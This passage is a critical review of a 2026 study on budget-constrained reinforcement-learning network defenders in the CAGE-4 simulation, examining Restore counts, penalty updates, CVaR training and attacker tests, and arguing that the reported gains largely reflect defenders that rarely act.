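In network defence, Silva tested a related idea in June 2026, limiting how much disruption a CAGE-4 team may cause in an episode. The main limit is 50 Restores, used as a stand-in for downtime. A second limit allows 10 Restores without a visible alert, and a third allows 20 changes to the traffic rules between zones. Silva chose these limits for the test, and they don't represent those of any real organisation.

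The constrained defenders train with a penalty weight $\lambda$ for each budget $B$. After each batch of episodes with average use $\hat J$, the weight changes to

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+0.01\,(\hat J-B)\big)$$

A batch that averages 355 Restores would therefore add about 3 points to the penalty for each later Restore. A fixed rule also blocks further Restores once a team uses up its budget.

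C-MAPPO-GAT adds these constraints to a multi-agent version of PPO that represents the network as a graph. ACD3-GAT has further components, including an estimate of CVaR, a memory of the attacker's behaviour and a screen that scores actions in advance.

| Defender | Restore orders per episode | Episodes over budget | Mean return | Mean of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 0% | −6,792 | −8,984 |
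| Random actions | 426 | 100% | −5,149 | −6,737 |
| Simple rules | 116 | 100% | −8,124 | −10,456 |
| MAPPO-GAT (no constraints) | 355 | 100% | −3,979 | −5,864 |
| CVaR-MAPPO (no constraints) | 430 | 100% | −5,131 | −6,509 |
| C-MAPPO-GAT | 15.5 | 0.3% | −6,992 | −9,694 |
| ACD3-GAT | 48.2 | 13.8% | −8,144 | −11,074 |

Every learner trained without constraints exceeded the Restore budget in every episode. Constrained training cut the share of episodes over budget to 0.3%. The share was 0.7% in two longer runs, and none of the 120 episodes on unfamiliar network layouts went over budget.

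The counts probably overstate the downtime. A Restore takes five steps, so 426 of them would occupy five defenders for 85% of a 500-step episode, which is implausible for a team that picks actions at random. The counts must include many orders that the simulator discarded because the defender was busy.

It is also doubtful how much of the improvement came from learning. The runs lasted 200 episodes, compared with 40,000 for Le and Stadler's CAGE-2 agent, and the results seem to include the training episodes. If they do, C-MAPPO-GAT was within budget almost from the first episode, before it could have learned to stay there. The penalty weight for Restores would then have stayed at about zero, and the fixed rule would account for most of the improvement. Silva leaves tests of the separate components to future work.

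### Did severe intrusions become rarer?

Security got worse by the benchmark's own score. C-MAPPO-GAT lost about 3,000 points more than the same kind of learner without constraints. A team that never acts did better than both constrained defenders, on average and in the worst 10% of episodes, and it also meets all three budgets perfectly. This weakens Silva's argument that the loss in return is necessary because no organisation could deploy a defender that ignores its budgets.

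The study does report fewer "catastrophic" episodes for C-MAPPO-GAT (none) than for MAPPO-GAT (3.5%). An episode counts as catastrophic if its average number of alerts exceeds 8. The team that never acts also has no catastrophic episodes, so the measure is a poor guide to how far the attacker got. The results show that responses became less disruptive, but without counts of Impact or of captured servers, they don't show that severe intrusions became rarer.

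Tests of CVaR are also discouraging. CVaR-MAPPO learns only from the worst 10% of episodes in each batch and has no operating budget. After 100 training episodes, it had apparently learned very little, since its mean return and number of Restores were almost the same as for random actions. A graph-based learner trained just as long on the ordinary mean did better, with a mean return of −4,387 and an average of −6,108 over its worst 10% of episodes. Each agent was trained only once, but the result is consistent with the noisy learning expected when an agent discards most of its data.

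ACD3-GAT is not a fair test of CVaR either. As printed, its update subtracts a tenth of the reward signal of the worst episode in every eight. That episode would then count slightly less than the others, whereas CVaR requires it to count more.

Silva also trained an attacker for 20 updates against one frozen copy of each defender. MAPPO-GAT's return fell by as much as 1,147 points, ACD3-GAT's by 541 and C-MAPPO-GAT's by 476. The smaller drops do not necessarily mean better protection, since a defender that rarely acts gives an attacker little to exploit. If MAPPO-GAT started near its usual average, its lowest return was still about 1,900 points above C-MAPPO-GAT's usual average. ACD3-GAT ended 680 points above its starting score, so the attacker trained against it was evidently not learning reliably.

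A defender can use few Restores and still protect the network well in CAGE-4. H-MARL Expert stays within Silva's budget, with about 37 Restores per episode, and loses only about 136 points. None of these experiments both trained a defender this good for CVaR and counted how often the attacker still reached Impact, so it is unknown how much such training could change its worst outcomes.
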